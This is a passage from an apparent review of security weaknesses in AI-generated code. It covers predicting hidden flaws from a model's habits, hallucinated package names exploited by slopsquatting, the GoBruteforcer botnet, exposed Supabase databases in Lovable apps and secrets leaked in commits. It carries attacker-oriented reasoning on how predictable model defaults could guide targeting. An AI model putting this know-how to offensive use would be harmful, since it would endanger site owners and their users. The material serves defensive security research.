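Many of the flagged files would not have worked as written. Only 27% to 35% of the files from leading models passed Shaw's validity checks. A user would have had to repair the rest, and might have changed the insecure settings in the process.

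Scanners can also miss real problems. Alsaid and colleagues asked three models to repair Terraform files that Checkov had flagged. For one model, they could compare the planned infrastructure before and after the repair in 14 real-world cases. In ten of these, by their account, the alert disappeared but the flaw remained. Nine of the ten involved a rule that they say forbids permissions over every resource, but Vargas and colleagues list the same rule number as a check for network traffic logs. If Vargas and colleagues are right, nobody had asked the model to narrow the permissions, so leaving them in place doesn't show that the repair failed. These cases would still show that a file can satisfy the rule it broke and keep an excessive permission.

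### How often the same setting recurs

None of these studies measured how often a model writes the same value for a setting, which an attacker would need to know. Shaw and Hase and colleagues collected one file from each model for each prompt.

Flood came closest, running tests five times on each of 20 models at a temperature of 1.0. The code differed between runs in 72.4% of files, but the security result barely changed in 67.8% of tests. In another 13.8%, the result varied between fully secure and fully vulnerable. These figures combine all kinds of code, and the security results show only whether an answer passed. Two files can fail the same test with different settings, and a stable result can mean that the code passed every time. Five runs are also too few to show that a default is strong.

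Firouzi and colleagues compared answers to Stack Overflow questions and found that code from GPT-4o and Gemini had an average text similarity of 72.5%, while each model's code was only about 41% similar to the accepted human answer. Apparently the models share habits that human experts do not, but text similarity does not show whether the models agree on any particular setting.

Omissions are the most predictable part of generated infrastructure code. When every valid file from three commercial models breaks at least one Checkov rule, an outsider can be fairly sure that a setting is missing. The cloud provider's default then applies, so whether the omission is dangerous depends on the provider. An attacker can look up that default in public documentation without sampling any model.

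Vargas and colleagues published their results, which include 595 answers to prompts with neither security wording nor a sample file, five for each model and task. Researchers could count the values in each field to get a first estimate of how often a bucket gets the same access rule. However, those tasks leave out access roles. An attacker could learn more from a predictable role than from a predictable bucket, because outsiders can often test whether a bucket is public but normally can't see what a role permits.

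## Prediction experiments: inferring hidden flaws from visible features

If a model tends to make the same mistake whenever it writes a particular feature, such as a login page or an upload form, the visible feature is a clue to a hidden flaw in the server code. To measure how reliable the clue is, researchers have to predict the flaws in programs they haven't examined and then check the predictions, rather than just count the model's choices. Kordonsky and colleagues did this in a paper for a workshop at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference.

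### How the experiment worked

The team used six models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, xAI's Grok coding model, and Composer, from the maker of the Cursor editor. Each model built five types of web application: online shops, internal business tools, social media sites, blogs and dashboards. For each type, the team learned from five tasks and tested on five others. It worded each learning task five ways, so each model produced 125 programs for learning and 25 for testing, or 900 across the six models. Another 150 smaller programs from a second benchmark brought the total to 1,050.

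The team scanned the programs with two static analysis tools, CodeQL and Semgrep, and treated their findings as the correct answers. For each model, the team compiled a table of the kinds of finding that tended to accompany each visible feature. To make predictions about a test program, it looked up the program's features in the table and combined the entries, which produced a list of about five kinds of finding for CodeQL and eight for Semgrep.

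If W is the set of kinds of finding on that list and V is the set that the scanner actually reported, the scores are:

success = 1 if W and V overlap, otherwise 0

coverage = |W ∩ V| / |V|

precision = |W ∩ V| / |W|

Suppose the list has five kinds of finding and the scanner reports two, one of which is on the list. The prediction counts as a success, with coverage of 50% and precision of 20%.

### Success rates

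At least one of the tables' predictions was correct in 69.4% of test programs under CodeQL and 72.5% under Semgrep, compared with 10.1% and 20.3% for random lists of the same length. The advantage under Semgrep did not come only from a few very common findings. With the three most common excluded, at least one prediction was still correct in 63.6% of programs, against 18.3% for random lists.

These rates probably leave out programs in which the scanner found nothing. The test set had 150 programs, but the paper's confidence intervals fit 68 successes out of 98 for CodeQL and 87 out of 120 for Semgrep. If the missing programs were clean, the success rates across all 150 would be about 45% and 58%. An attacker can't tell in advance which applications are clean, so the lower figures are more realistic.

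The programs with findings seem to have had only a few kinds each. For three of the models under CodeQL, average success and average coverage were identical (both were 85% for Claude Opus 4.5, for example). That can happen only if every successful list contained everything the scanner found, which is much easier when there are only one or two kinds to predict.

The predictions transferred well to unfamiliar types of application. The table shows how often at least one prediction was correct when the learning programs included the type being tested and when they did not.

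| Model | CodeQL, type included | CodeQL, type excluded | Semgrep, type included | Semgrep, type excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.0% | 78.9% | 88.0% | 85.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.0% | 80.9% | 86.0% | 85.4% |
| Composer | 78.3% | 75.1% | 82.0% | 80.7% |
| Grok | 76.7% | 75.0% | 73.0% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.0% | 71.3% | 84.0% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.0% | 57.1% | 75.3% | 69.6% |

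These averages give each application type equal weight, and most are higher than the pooled rates of 69.4% and 72.5%. They are also based on very few programs per type. For GPT-5.2's internal tools, the success rate under CodeQL was 60% when examples of that type were included and 88% when they were excluded. Excluding relevant examples is unlikely to have helped, so the difference is probably noise.

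Results on the second benchmark were erratic, with many categories scoring either 0% or 100%. Its programs had 2.5 identifiable features on average, compared with 8.6 in the main benchmark, so there was less to base a prediction on.

### What a successful prediction means

The paper's "attack success rate", its main measure, counts a prediction as a success if it matches a scanner finding, even if nobody broke into the application. The prediction still counts if the scanner finds the flaw in a different feature from the one the table associates it with. In a demonstration on one application that it had generated itself, the team confirmed two of three predicted weaknesses. It could not confirm or rule out the third because the database wasn't running.

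For five of the six models, most predictions were wrong. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest precision, at 54.4%, and GPT-5.2 came second, at 36.2%. A list of five to eight possibilities is still short enough for an attacker to check, even if most are wrong.

Some of the matches were also false alarms. When the team reviewed a random sample of findings by hand, 82% of CodeQL's and 74% of Semgrep's were real flaws. If false alarms were as easy to predict as real flaws, only about 40% to 45% of the predictions for Gemini 3 Pro would have matched a real flaw. But scanners also miss flaws, so some of the predictions the team scored as wrong may have been right.

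The way Kordonsky and colleagues identified features may have made prediction easier than it would be in practice. A real attacker would browse the application and note its features. The team instead used a program that reads source code and, according to the published description, starts from a line flagged by a scanner. If they labelled the test programs this way, each feature list contained only features near a scanner finding, and a visitor could not know which features those were. The team checked by hand that the labelled features were visible to users, but that check would not show whether the lists left out visible features that had no findings.

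### Whether the same flaws recur

The paper also measures recurrence directly, counting two flaws as the same only if they affect the same feature. For rephrased prompts, the score is the share of a task's flaws that appear under at least two of the five wordings. For example, if the five programs for one task contain ten different flaws and three appear in more than one program, the score is 30%.

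Average scores ranged from 12% for Grok to 36% for Composer, so for every model most flaws appeared under only one wording. A few flaws probably recur often while many are rare, much as GPT-5.2's passwords differed as whole strings but shared fragments. If all flaws were instead equally likely, the scores would mean that each appeared in about 6% to 18% of the programs for its task. The models answered each wording only once, so the experiment can't separate the effect of wording from ordinary variation between runs.

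The success rate can be high even when recurrence is low because an attacker gets several guesses and needs only one to be right. The success measure also doesn't depend on which feature has the flaw.

Transfer between application types is the share of one type's flaws that also appear in at least one of the other four. For example, if a model's online shops contain ten different flaws and six also appear in its blogs, dashboards or other applications, the score is 60%. Average scores ranged from 42% for GPT-5.2 to 59% for Gemini 3 Pro.

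For all six models, these scores were higher than the scores for recurrence within a type, which measure the share of a type's flaws that appear in at least two programs of that type. The average gap was about 17 percentage points. Kordonsky and colleagues take this as evidence that many flaws come from general coding habits rather than from the kind of application.

The comparison isn't fair, because four types contain more programs than one. Suppose every flaw has a 1% chance of appearing in any program of any type, and there are 30 programs of each type. The score within a type would be about 14%, but the score across types would be about 70%, because 120 other programs could contain a match. The difference in the number of programs can therefore produce a gap on its own. The successful predictions on excluded types are better evidence of general habits.

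### How much depends on knowing the model

To test whether the tables contained information specific to each model, the team replaced each model's table with one chosen at random from the other five. Coverage under Semgrep fell by 16.4 percentage points, which the paper describes as a 1.36-fold reduction. Together, these figures imply a fall from about 62% to 46%.

A random list would do much worse than the wrong table. It would contain about 8 of the 39 kinds of finding eligible for the Semgrep tables, so its average coverage could not be much more than 21%. By this estimate, the wrong table kept roughly 60% to 75% of the right table's advantage over random guessing, so much of the predictive power appears to be common to all the models.

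The rest seems to depend on the model. With the wrong table, the success rate fell by 25.7 points for Grok's programs, 14.3 for Composer's and 13.8 for Claude's, far more than the variation between repeated runs. Some of that loss may come from differences in table size, though. Composer's published table covers 28 features and Gemini 3 Flash's covers 7, so an attacker using the smaller one would have fewer predictions to try.

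An attacker who wants the right table has to identify the model first. Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, trained a classifier on programs from 20 models. It identified the right model 95.8% of the time among five candidates and 88.5% among all 20. The method still worked on compressed JavaScript, which many websites send to browsers. But the study used server code, which an outsider normally can't see, and each program came from a single model. Real applications may combine code from several models with human edits. The wrong-table test suggests that misidentifying the model would weaken the attack but not defeat it.

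Research on ordinary bugs has also found that some failures are shared across models and others are model-specific. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve models' solutions to 224 programming problems. Solutions from different models failed the same tests far more often than if their failures were independent, and solutions from the same model overlapped even more. The study measured wrong answers rather than security flaws, so it supports the general pattern but doesn't show how large the effect is for security flaws.

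Shared failures can have causes other than shared training. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) examined 48 agent-written versions of one program and found that many of the shared failures occurred where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. The experiment repeated a much older one in which separate human programmers had also failed on the same inputs.

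### Similar flaws across seven models

If much of the pattern is shared by all models, other studies should find that different models make similar mistakes. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) looked for such mistakes with formal verification, which uses mathematical reasoning to establish what a program can do. They gave seven models 500 prompts for security-sensitive code, 100 in each of five categories, and collected 3,500 answers. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 4 Scout.

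Their tool first searches for suspicious patterns, then expresses some of them as equations for Z3, a solver that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions. Suppose a program reserves memory for n numbers at four bytes each. In 32-bit arithmetic, results wrap round to zero at 2³², so if n is 2³⁰ + 1, the program reserves 4 bytes instead of more than four billion. It then writes far beyond the space it reserved. Such a value of n is called a *witness*.

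The tool flagged 55.8% of the answers, ranging from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. Z3 found a witness in 1,055 cases, or 30% of all answers. The other flagged answers only matched a suspicious pattern.

| Category | Average share of answers flagged |
|---|---|
| Integer arithmetic | 87% |
| Memory allocation | 67% |
| Input handling | 56% |
| Authentication | 44% |
| Cryptography | 25% |

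Similar overall failure rates do not prove that the models share flaws, because two models can each fail half the prompts without failing the same ones. In integer arithmetic, however, the failures must overlap heavily. If seven models fail 87% of prompts on average, then about six of them fail the average prompt. In cryptography, fewer than two models fail the average prompt, so the rates alone show little about overlap. Blain and Noiseux have published their labelled answers, which researchers could use to count how often the models failed the same prompts.

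Larger datasets show similar rates. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs generated by nine models. It found that at least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and that the models differed only marginally and made broadly the same errors. Ghanem attributes the similarity to overlapping training data.

Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, compared flaws by type. They gave ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini identical requests for three office automation scripts. Nine of the 17 classes of flaw in the resulting scripts appeared in the work of all three assistants. But the study was tiny, with one answer to each request and another AI model as the reviewer. They also limited the reviewer to five findings per script, and it returned the maximum of 45 for the nine scripts. This limit may be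 why they found no assistant much safer than the others.

#### What the solver can prove

A witness proves that a calculation can go wrong under the solver's assumptions, but not that an attacker can make it happen. Blain and Noiseux assumed 32-bit arithmetic. Most current computers calculate memory sizes with 64 bits, so the value in the example would not cause an overflow on them. The program might also reject such a large number before using it. Blain and Noiseux tested seven findings by running the code, and six produced a fault or a successful attack. They chose those seven themselves, so the result can't be extended to all 1,055 findings.

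The study has other limits. Its prompts concentrated on code where mistakes are likely to matter, so 55.8% does not estimate the rate for ordinary requests. But in a smaller test, explicit security instructions barely lowered the rate. The models were older or smaller than the best available at the time, and the study did not compare their code with human-written code. The two researchers also founded the company that makes the tool.

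Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026) make that comparison for short C++ programs in *The Illusion of Safety*. They collected 7,223 solutions by three open models and 1,695 by people to the same competitive programming tasks. A formal verification tool reached a verdict on 39.9% of the programs. Of those, it found violations in 60.1% of the human programs and 56.9% of the generated ones. A high rate from such a tool is therefore weak evidence that models write worse code than people. The tool checks every possible input, including those the task rules out, so many of its violations could never occur in a valid test.

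Running the programs gave the opposite ranking. Checks for memory and arithmetic errors during execution found errors in 9.3% of the generated programs that compiled, but only 2.6% of the human-written ones. After accounting for differences between tasks and in how many tests each program passed, the odds of an error were still about twice as high for generated code. When the models solved the tasks again, the rates varied by at most 1.8 percentage points over three rounds. The error rate is therefore a stable property of each model, although the particular programs with errors may have differed between rounds.

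### Comparison with an expert

Security testers already use visible features as clues. A tester who sees a login page or an upload form knows which weaknesses are common there, whoever wrote the code. Kordonsky and colleagues acknowledge this practice but compared their tables only with random lists, so their results don't show whether the tables would predict flaws better than an experienced tester with the same number of guesses.

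An expert might do quite well at guessing an application's flaws. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) found at least one vulnerability in 91.0% of deployed applications that people had built mainly by instructing an AI. The risk was concentrated in access control, injection and authentication, which are familiar starting points for a tester. The 91.0% covers every kind of vulnerability, so a guess at any one kind would be right less often. But some of the suggestions in the prediction tables are also obvious. Five of the six published tables include the lack of a limit on how often a visitor can repeat a request, a generic weakness that a competent tester would check for anyway.

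Experience with human code may also not be enough, because a tester who relied on it could look for the wrong flaws first. In Mahmud and colleagues' runtime checks of C++ contest solutions, one type of arithmetic overflow was about eight times as frequent in generated code as in human code, and one type of memory overflow was about ten times as frequent. Reads outside the bounds of an array were more frequent in human code. However, nobody seems to have made the same comparison for web applications.

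A fair test would give experts and the tables the same visible features and number of guesses. It should also include one list of the most common findings, used for every application. If that list did as well as the tables, the visible features would not improve the predictions. If experts did as well as the tables, an attacker would gain little accuracy from studying models, because ordinary knowledge of web applications would be enough. The tables could still be cheaper to use on thousands of applications, since the team spent only $419.40 on its experiments.

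## Field observation: registries, botnets and live applications

Kordonsky and colleagues tested their prediction tables only on applications they generated themselves, so evidence about real attacks must come from other sources, mainly package registries, a botnet's password lists, scans of live websites and leaked secrets on GitHub.

Showing that an attacker has exploited a predictable default requires evidence that a model chose the vulnerable detail in the victim's software, that someone attacked through that detail, and that the attacker tried it because models tend to choose it. No published case seems to establish all three. The evidence that models contributed to the confirmed attacks is weak, and there is little evidence that criminals have attacked the generated software that is clearly unsafe.

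### Registrations of invented names

Churilov, who found 104 package names that all five tested models invented, got an unplanned chance to see whether publishing such names attracts registrations. On 29 April 2026, Churilov privately sent an earlier version of the list to PyPI's security team and to Socket, a package-monitoring company. The next day, Churilov accidentally put the list in a public code repository, where it stayed until 7 November. Before looking up any registrations, Churilov wrote a plan for comparing the published names with the unpublished ones.

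Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%. The rate was almost the same for the published names (1 of 104) and the unpublished ones (24 of 2,178). For the 24 unpublished names that were registered, the median time to registration was 89 days.

Names that all five models invent may be more attractive than rarer ones, so Churilov's main test compared them with names that exactly four models invent, matched by length and frequency. None of the 87 published names had been registered, compared with 2 of the 101 unpublished names, a difference of −2.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.9 to +2.5).

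A 95% confidence interval is calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repeated experiments. This interval includes zero, so the data are compatible with publication having no effect, but also with quite a large one. If people register about 1% of invented names anyway, an increase of 2.5 points would more than triple the rate. For the simpler comparison of all 104 names with all 2,178, the upper limit is +4.2 points, nearly a fivefold increase. Churilov calculates that the study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if publication raised the rate from 1% to about 10.5%.

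Many of the published names were probably never available. PyPI's security team told Churilov that its rules left about a third of the PyPI names on the earlier list (41) open to registration. If the same share applies to the main test, about 25 of its 76 published PyPI names were available, plus at most 11 npm names. Zero registrations among 36 available names is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. The unpublished names presumably faced the same rules, so the comparison can still be fair, but far fewer names could be registered than the totals suggest, which made a difference harder to detect.

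Few people may have seen the list. Users downloaded the archived copy 20 times, and one outsider made a public copy of the repository. The 13 names that Churilov printed in earlier versions of the paper probably had more readers, and the only published name that anyone registered was one of them. But that package was empty, and one registration is very weak evidence.

Even a much larger study of this kind could miss slopsquatting, because an attacker who samples models doesn't need a published list and would find names from both groups. The overall rate of 1.1% is more relevant, but it needs a baseline, because models and developers of genuine projects both choose names that sound right for the task. Nobody seems to have measured how often people register equally plausible names that no model invents.

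Churilov did not inspect the contents of 22 of the 25 registered packages, so the number with malware is unknown. At least one contained malware, and npm removed it. This is the closest case among them to a confirmed slopsquatting attack, because models invented the name before someone published malware under it. However, nobody has shown that the attacker got the name from a model or that anyone installed the package.

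### Malware records and download counts

Models also suggest at least 23 names that had hosted malware before Churilov's experiment, 13 on npm and 10 on PyPI. The registries have removed the malware, but Churilov considers the names natural targets because models still suggest them. npm now holds its 13 names with placeholder packages. They are probably safe for now, because Socket judged that an attacker could not exploit another name held that way.

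The overlap between malware names and model suggestions has several possible explanations, and Churilov's data can't distinguish between them. Attackers may have sampled names from earlier models. They may instead have used ordinary typosquatting, registering slight misspellings of popular package names, and models may make similar mistakes. Or models may have learned the names from the malicious packages or from web pages about them.

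Some of the packages may have come from security researchers rather than criminals. Researchers publish suspicious packages to demonstrate a weakness and claim a reward from the affected company. Churilov used the OSV database to identify malware. An episode of the OpenSourceMalware show attributes between 25% and 41% of the malicious packages entering that database between October 2024 and January 2025 to such researchers.

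The best-known evidence that people install packages that models invented is a harmless test by Bar Lanyado. According to Durnas's *What is Slopsquatting?*, Lanyado noticed in early 2024 that models kept suggesting a non-existent package name for a tool from Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He published an empty package under that name on PyPI, and it received more than 30,000 downloads in three months. Alibaba had copied the incorrect install command into the instructions for one of its public projects.

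The 30,000 downloads aren't a count of potential victims. Mirrors, which keep copies of a registry's packages, and security scanners download new packages automatically. Build servers may download the same package every time a developer changes a project, so one busy project can produce thousands of downloads. Some people may also have copied the command from Alibaba's instructions without asking a model. The test shows that an invented name can get into a real company's project, but not how many people or companies a malicious version would have reached.

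Durnas describes a malicious npm package that may have been a real attack of this kind. The package's name is a shortened version of a genuine code-checking plug-in's name, and it was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February. Durnas suggests that some downloads may follow model recommendations, while others may come from old documentation or projects that already depend on the package. A person could also easily shorten the name by mistake. Durnas writes for Aikido, which sells package scanning, but acknowledges that the company can't prove what the attackers intended.

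OpenSourceMalware claims that a model invented the name of another npm package and that an attacker exploited it. The package had 168,000 downloads and was still available after someone reported it. As with Lanyado's package, the download count does not show how many people installed it or whether a model recommended it to them.

### A name that spread by copying

A model merged the names of two real tools into react-codeshift, and the name spread much further than one user's project. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* traces it to a change in a public repository on 17 October 2025. The change added 47 *skill files*, which are instructions that a coding agent reads before doing a particular kind of task. A model had written the files, apparently without human review, and at least two included an instruction to fetch and run react-codeshift from npm.

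By the time Eriksen registered the name on 14 January 2026, 237 repositories contained the instruction. About 100 were copies of the original repository with the file in the same place. One user had copied it into more than 30 projects, and someone had translated it into Japanese. None of the 237 was a major repository, and Eriksen reports no victims.

Eriksen reports that the package had about 74 downloads on its first day and then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 on the following days. He says mirrors and scanners usually download a new package 60 to 100 times on its first day, and a package nobody wants then gets no more downloads. He therefore attributes the later downloads to agents following the skill files. That is plausible, but the counts don't identify who made the requests. Even if he is right, agents made at most 12 of the roughly 86 downloads.

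This incident is only a partial example of an exploitable model default. The model may have invented the name only once, and people then spread it by copying files. An attacker could have found the name without querying a model, by searching GitHub for commands that use unregistered packages, as Eriksen did.

People also write instructions that refer to missing packages. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen says he started looking for such names after the documentation for a JavaScript database library included an instruction to run a package that did not exist. It is hard to say how much models have added to this problem without separate counts of the missing names that come from people and from models.

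### GoBruteforcer

Attacks by the GoBruteforcer botnet are much better documented, but their connection to models is weaker. Check Point Research found that the botnet breaks into databases and file-transfer servers by guessing logins, and that its operators had stolen some cryptocurrency. Researchers first described the botnet publicly in 2023, and Check Point began seeing a more sophisticated version in mid-2025.

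Infected machines scan random internet addresses and try logins on the servers they find. For each task, the operators' server sends 200 logins, drawing the passwords from a pool of typically 375 to 600 common weak ones. The operators change the user names several times a week. They also adapt their guesses to particular targets, for example by trying cryptocurrency-themed names on the databases of blockchain projects.

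Check Point blames the current wave of attacks on people reusing AI-generated server configurations and on old server software with weak default logins. The evidence for the second cause is stronger. The malware's built-in logins for file-transfer servers match the default accounts of known products, particularly XAMPP, a web server package meant for testing. Check Point considers this a strong indication that the operators intended to attack XAMPP installations.

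The evidence for the first cause is that the botnet's lists contain stock user names like those in the two models' database snippets. But most of those names are older than the models. Check Point does not think the botnet specifically targets AI-assisted installations, and claims only that widespread use of models may help the attacks succeed.

Check Point's claim is reasonable, because models could put old user names on many new servers. A botnet also needs the right password, but other studies have found placeholder secrets and test accounts with weak passwords in generated applications, so a model may sometimes supply both the user name and the password. Check Point does not report how many compromised servers used a configuration that a model wrote, or how often people choose the same user names without a model.

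A better sign of deliberate targeting would be a guessed credential that models often generate but older tutorials don't contain, such as one of the complicated passwords that a model repeats. Check Point reports no such guess.

#### The estimate of 50,000 servers

Check Point estimates that more than 50,000 servers may be vulnerable. It compared the botnet's credentials with about 10 million leaked passwords and found an overlap of 2.44%, then applied that percentage to the number of database servers that anyone can reach from the internet:

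0.0244 × 2.23 million MySQL servers ≈ 54,400

0.0244 × 560,000 PostgreSQL servers ≈ 13,700

(Check Point's own figure for MySQL is 54,600, presumably because it used less rounded inputs.)

The calculation assumes that people who run databases choose passwords much like those in the leaked collection. Check Point describes the result as a rough upper limit, because the calculation does not account for whether the botnet has the right user name or whether the server accepts logins from unfamiliar machines. The result does not depend on whether anyone used a model to set up the databases.

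### Open databases in applications built with Lovable

The clearest example of a recurring unsafe choice in live software comes from Lovable, a service that builds web applications from a user's description. Many web applications have a server that checks each request before passing it to the database. In a typical Lovable application, code in the visitor's browser instead contacts a hosted database directly, often one from Supabase. The browser uses a key that Supabase intends to be public, so the key does not restrict who can connect.

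Protection depends on *row-level security*, database rules that determine which records each visitor may read or change. If the rules are missing or too broad, a stranger may be able to read other users' records, even if the application's pages never display them.

In *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*, Palmer (2025) describes finding this problem on 20 March 2025, on a site where he could retrieve the email addresses of about 500 users. He and a colleague then wrote a script to check the homepages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase. It found 303 inadequately protected database addresses on 170 of the sites (10.3%). The exposed information included names, phone numbers, payment details and keys for paid services.

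The script did not look beyond the homepages or log in, so it probably missed some exposed data. It tested only showcased projects, which may be more polished than most. Palmer and his colleague worked for Replit, a competitor of Lovable, but other researchers have since found the same problem.

#### The disputed vulnerability record

NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025) describes access rules that let strangers read or write to arbitrary database tables in sites that Lovable had generated up to 15 April 2025. A CVE entry usually describes a flaw in a particular program, but this one describes a flaw that Lovable put into many of the applications it generated. That makes it the official record closest to a dangerous model default. The entry is marked "Disputed" because Lovable holds that each customer is responsible for protecting their application's data.

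Most customers leave the access rule unspecified. Palmer wrote in his formal disclosure that the rules could be too permissive by default unless the user asked for protection. He suspected that many users did not understand row-level security and that Lovable created insecure database requests for them. But the public evidence doesn't show how much of the problem came from the model, Lovable's instructions to it, or users' changes.

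Supabase's defaults also seem to have contributed. Abbi Labs' *Security monitoring for AI-built apps* says that on 30 October Supabase stopped making new tables available through its data interface by default. Existing tables keep their previous access.

Evidence of real attacks is limited. On 14 April 2025, an engineer at the software company Palantir publicly demonstrated the flaw by extracting home addresses, personal debts and service keys from Lovable sites. Palmer cited this as active exploitation. In June, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded the exploitation status only as "poc" (proof of concept), according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). CISA also judged that attackers could automate the attack.

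Lovable added a security scan on 24 April 2025, but Palmer says it checked only whether an access rule existed, not whether the rule was correct. A month later, he could still read and add records on the site, maintained by a Lovable employee, where he had first found the problem. He even created a record marked as paid without paying.

### Large scans in 2025 and 2026

The largest scan of Lovable applications came from Crissy Field, a German security company, and the newspaper *Handelsblatt*. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) reports that the two found 159,041 Lovable projects in a public web archive and examined the 34,545 that used Supabase. UpGuard, another security company, scanned sites using Supabase whether or not AI had built them, and Abbi Labs summarises UpGuard's results. Symbiotic Security's *We scanned 1,072 vibe coded apps* covers a smaller group of AI-built sites.

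| Scan | Sites tested | Broader count | Narrower count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer, March 2025 | 1,645 showcase projects | 170 (10%) with inadequately protected database addresses | Not reported |
| UpGuard, September 2026 | About 300,000 sites using Supabase | 16,326 (5%) with tables anyone could read | 9,104 (3%) with personal data |
| Crissy Field, November 2026 | 34,545 Lovable projects using Supabase | 24,664 (71%) sending database records without a login | 7,403 (21%) sending records with email addresses |
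| Symbiotic Security | 1,072 AI-built sites | 1,046 (98%) with at least one flaw | 39 (4%) with fully readable tables |

Broad counts such as Crissy Field's 71% are not leak rates, because shops and blogs have to show their products and posts to visitors who haven't logged in. Email addresses are more worrying, though some may be public contact details. *Lovable AI Data Leak* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that about 4,000 of the applications were leaking private data, including passport scans and private messages. That is about 12% of the projects using Supabase, or 2.5% of all the Lovable projects in the archive.

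The 12% cannot be compared with Palmer's 10.3%, because his percentage includes showcase projects that did not use Supabase, and he counted badly protected addresses whether or not they contained private data. The scans therefore don't show whether Lovable applications became safer between 2025 and 2026.

Symbiotic Security's results depend even more on which flaws are counted. Almost every site had some flaw, 16% had a critical one, and 4% had fully readable tables. The company also reports that strangers could delete records on 172 sites, over four times as many as had fully readable tables. This is odd because owners are more likely to leave data open to reading than to deletion. Supabase can return a success response to a deletion request even when its access rules blocked the deletion, so a scan that relied on the response would count some protected sites as vulnerable.

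Other scans counted flaws rather than sites. Escape's *Methodology* describes how the company found over 2,000 high-impact vulnerabilities in applications from several AI builders, including more than 4,000 applications made with Lovable. The company found the applications with a search engine for internet-connected systems and added others from Reddit discussions. One badly built application can have many flaws, so the total does not show what share of the applications were unsafe.

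Vulnerability counts also rise with application size. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* found an average of 2.13 vulnerabilities in small applications and 12.38 in the largest. A scan that includes many large applications will therefore tend to find more flaws per application, even if the code is no worse line for line. The study does support the scans' focus on access rules, since broken access control affected 64% of the applications and was the largest category, with 339 of the 1,186 vulnerabilities.

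#### Whether the exposed data is real

In May 2026, Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* covered research by the security company RedAccess into exposed applications. The companies behind the builders dispute some of the findings. In *Thousands of Vibe-Coded Apps Expose Corporate and Personal Data*, Wix, which owns the builder Base44, said that anyone could easily fabricate an application that seemed to contain real user data, and that nobody had given it a verified example. It also said that users deliberately choose to make their applications public.

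The first objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to every case. Developers often fill unfinished applications with invented customers, and a scanner that finds a table of names and addresses can't automatically determine whether the people exist. However, Palmer's first discovery involved people who had used a working service, and Crissy Field's examples include a forum with over 80,000 profiles and more than 200,000 chat messages.

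RedAccess also found phishing sites that criminals had built with Lovable to imitate companies such as Bank of America and FedEx. These are a different problem, because the attackers did not need to exploit a default in anyone else's site.

#### What an attacker gains

These scans count what researchers could read, so they don't show how often criminals have read the same data. They also don't show that predicting the default gives an attacker much advantage over checking for it, which can be quick. Palmer's script tested over a thousand sites in about a day.

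The regularity mainly helps an attacker decide where to look. Escape could recognise Lovable applications automatically from the outside, and the applications handle data in similar ways. An attacker can therefore write one test and use it on thousands of sites.

None of the scans has a proper comparison group of sites built without AI. UpGuard's sample probably includes some, but its totals don't separate them. UpGuard's 5% figure can't serve as a baseline for Lovable either, because UpGuard requested a single table from each site, while Crissy Field examined the records that pages sent when they loaded.

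Escape, Symbiotic Security, UpGuard and Abbi Labs all sell scanning or monitoring, so they have a reason to emphasise broad counts such as 98%.

### Secrets in public code

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) examined 1.94 billion public commits (saved sets of changes to a project) from 2025. It reports that 3.2% of commits made with the help of Claude Code leaked a secret, compared with 1.5% of all commits.

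Secrets in Claude Code commits peaked at 31 per 1,000 commits in August, about 2.4 times the human rate, but fell to 13 per 1,000 by December, effectively the same as the human rate. GitGuardian notes that the decline coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September and suggests that either the model or the way people used it had improved.

The annual and monthly figures are inconsistent, because a yearly average of 3.2% can't be higher than the worst month's 3.1%. The percentages may also not measure what the report says they do. GitGuardian found 28.65 million secrets in the 1.94 billion commits, or about 1.5 per 100 commits. If some commits contained several secrets, fewer than 1.5% of commits contained any. The report is better evidence that Claude Code commits leaked more secrets for part of 2025 than of the size of the difference.

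Larger commits may explain much of that difference. From April, Claude Code commits contained about twice as many lines as other commits. With twice the lines and about twice the secrets, the annual rates of secrets per line would be nearly equal. GitGuardian says in one place that commit sizes had evened out by the end of the year and in another that Claude Code commits were still consistently larger, so it is hard to tell whether size also explains the later decline.

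The groups are also difficult to separate. GitGuardian identifies Claude Code commits by a line in the commit message that names Claude as a co-author, so a commit looks like human work if the developer removes that line. Claude Code users may also differ from other developers in their experience and choice of projects. GitGuardian sells tools for detecting leaked secrets, but it warns against blaming the difference simply on the coding tool, because developers decide what to commit.

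These leaks are different from a model choosing the same password for many people. More than half of the secrets in GitGuardian's data were credentials for an identifiable service, such as a payment processor or a cloud provider. The service issues these keys, so a model can't invent a working one. Writing a key into a public file is unsafe because an attacker can read it there without guessing.

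Human-written documentation also encourages developers to hardcode secrets. Popular setup guides for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to other tools, often recommend putting keys directly in configuration files, so a developer who follows them can leak a key without using a model to write the configuration. GitGuardian found 24,008 secrets in public configuration files for the protocol, and 2,117 of them still worked.

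## Intervention experiments: instructions, training and automatic checks

A user can counter a model's unsafe default by asking for secure code in the prompt, and a model maker can train the model to write secure code without being asked. Either can also run a program that checks the result. Registries, hosting companies and lawmakers can limit the harm from unsafe choices that these measures miss.

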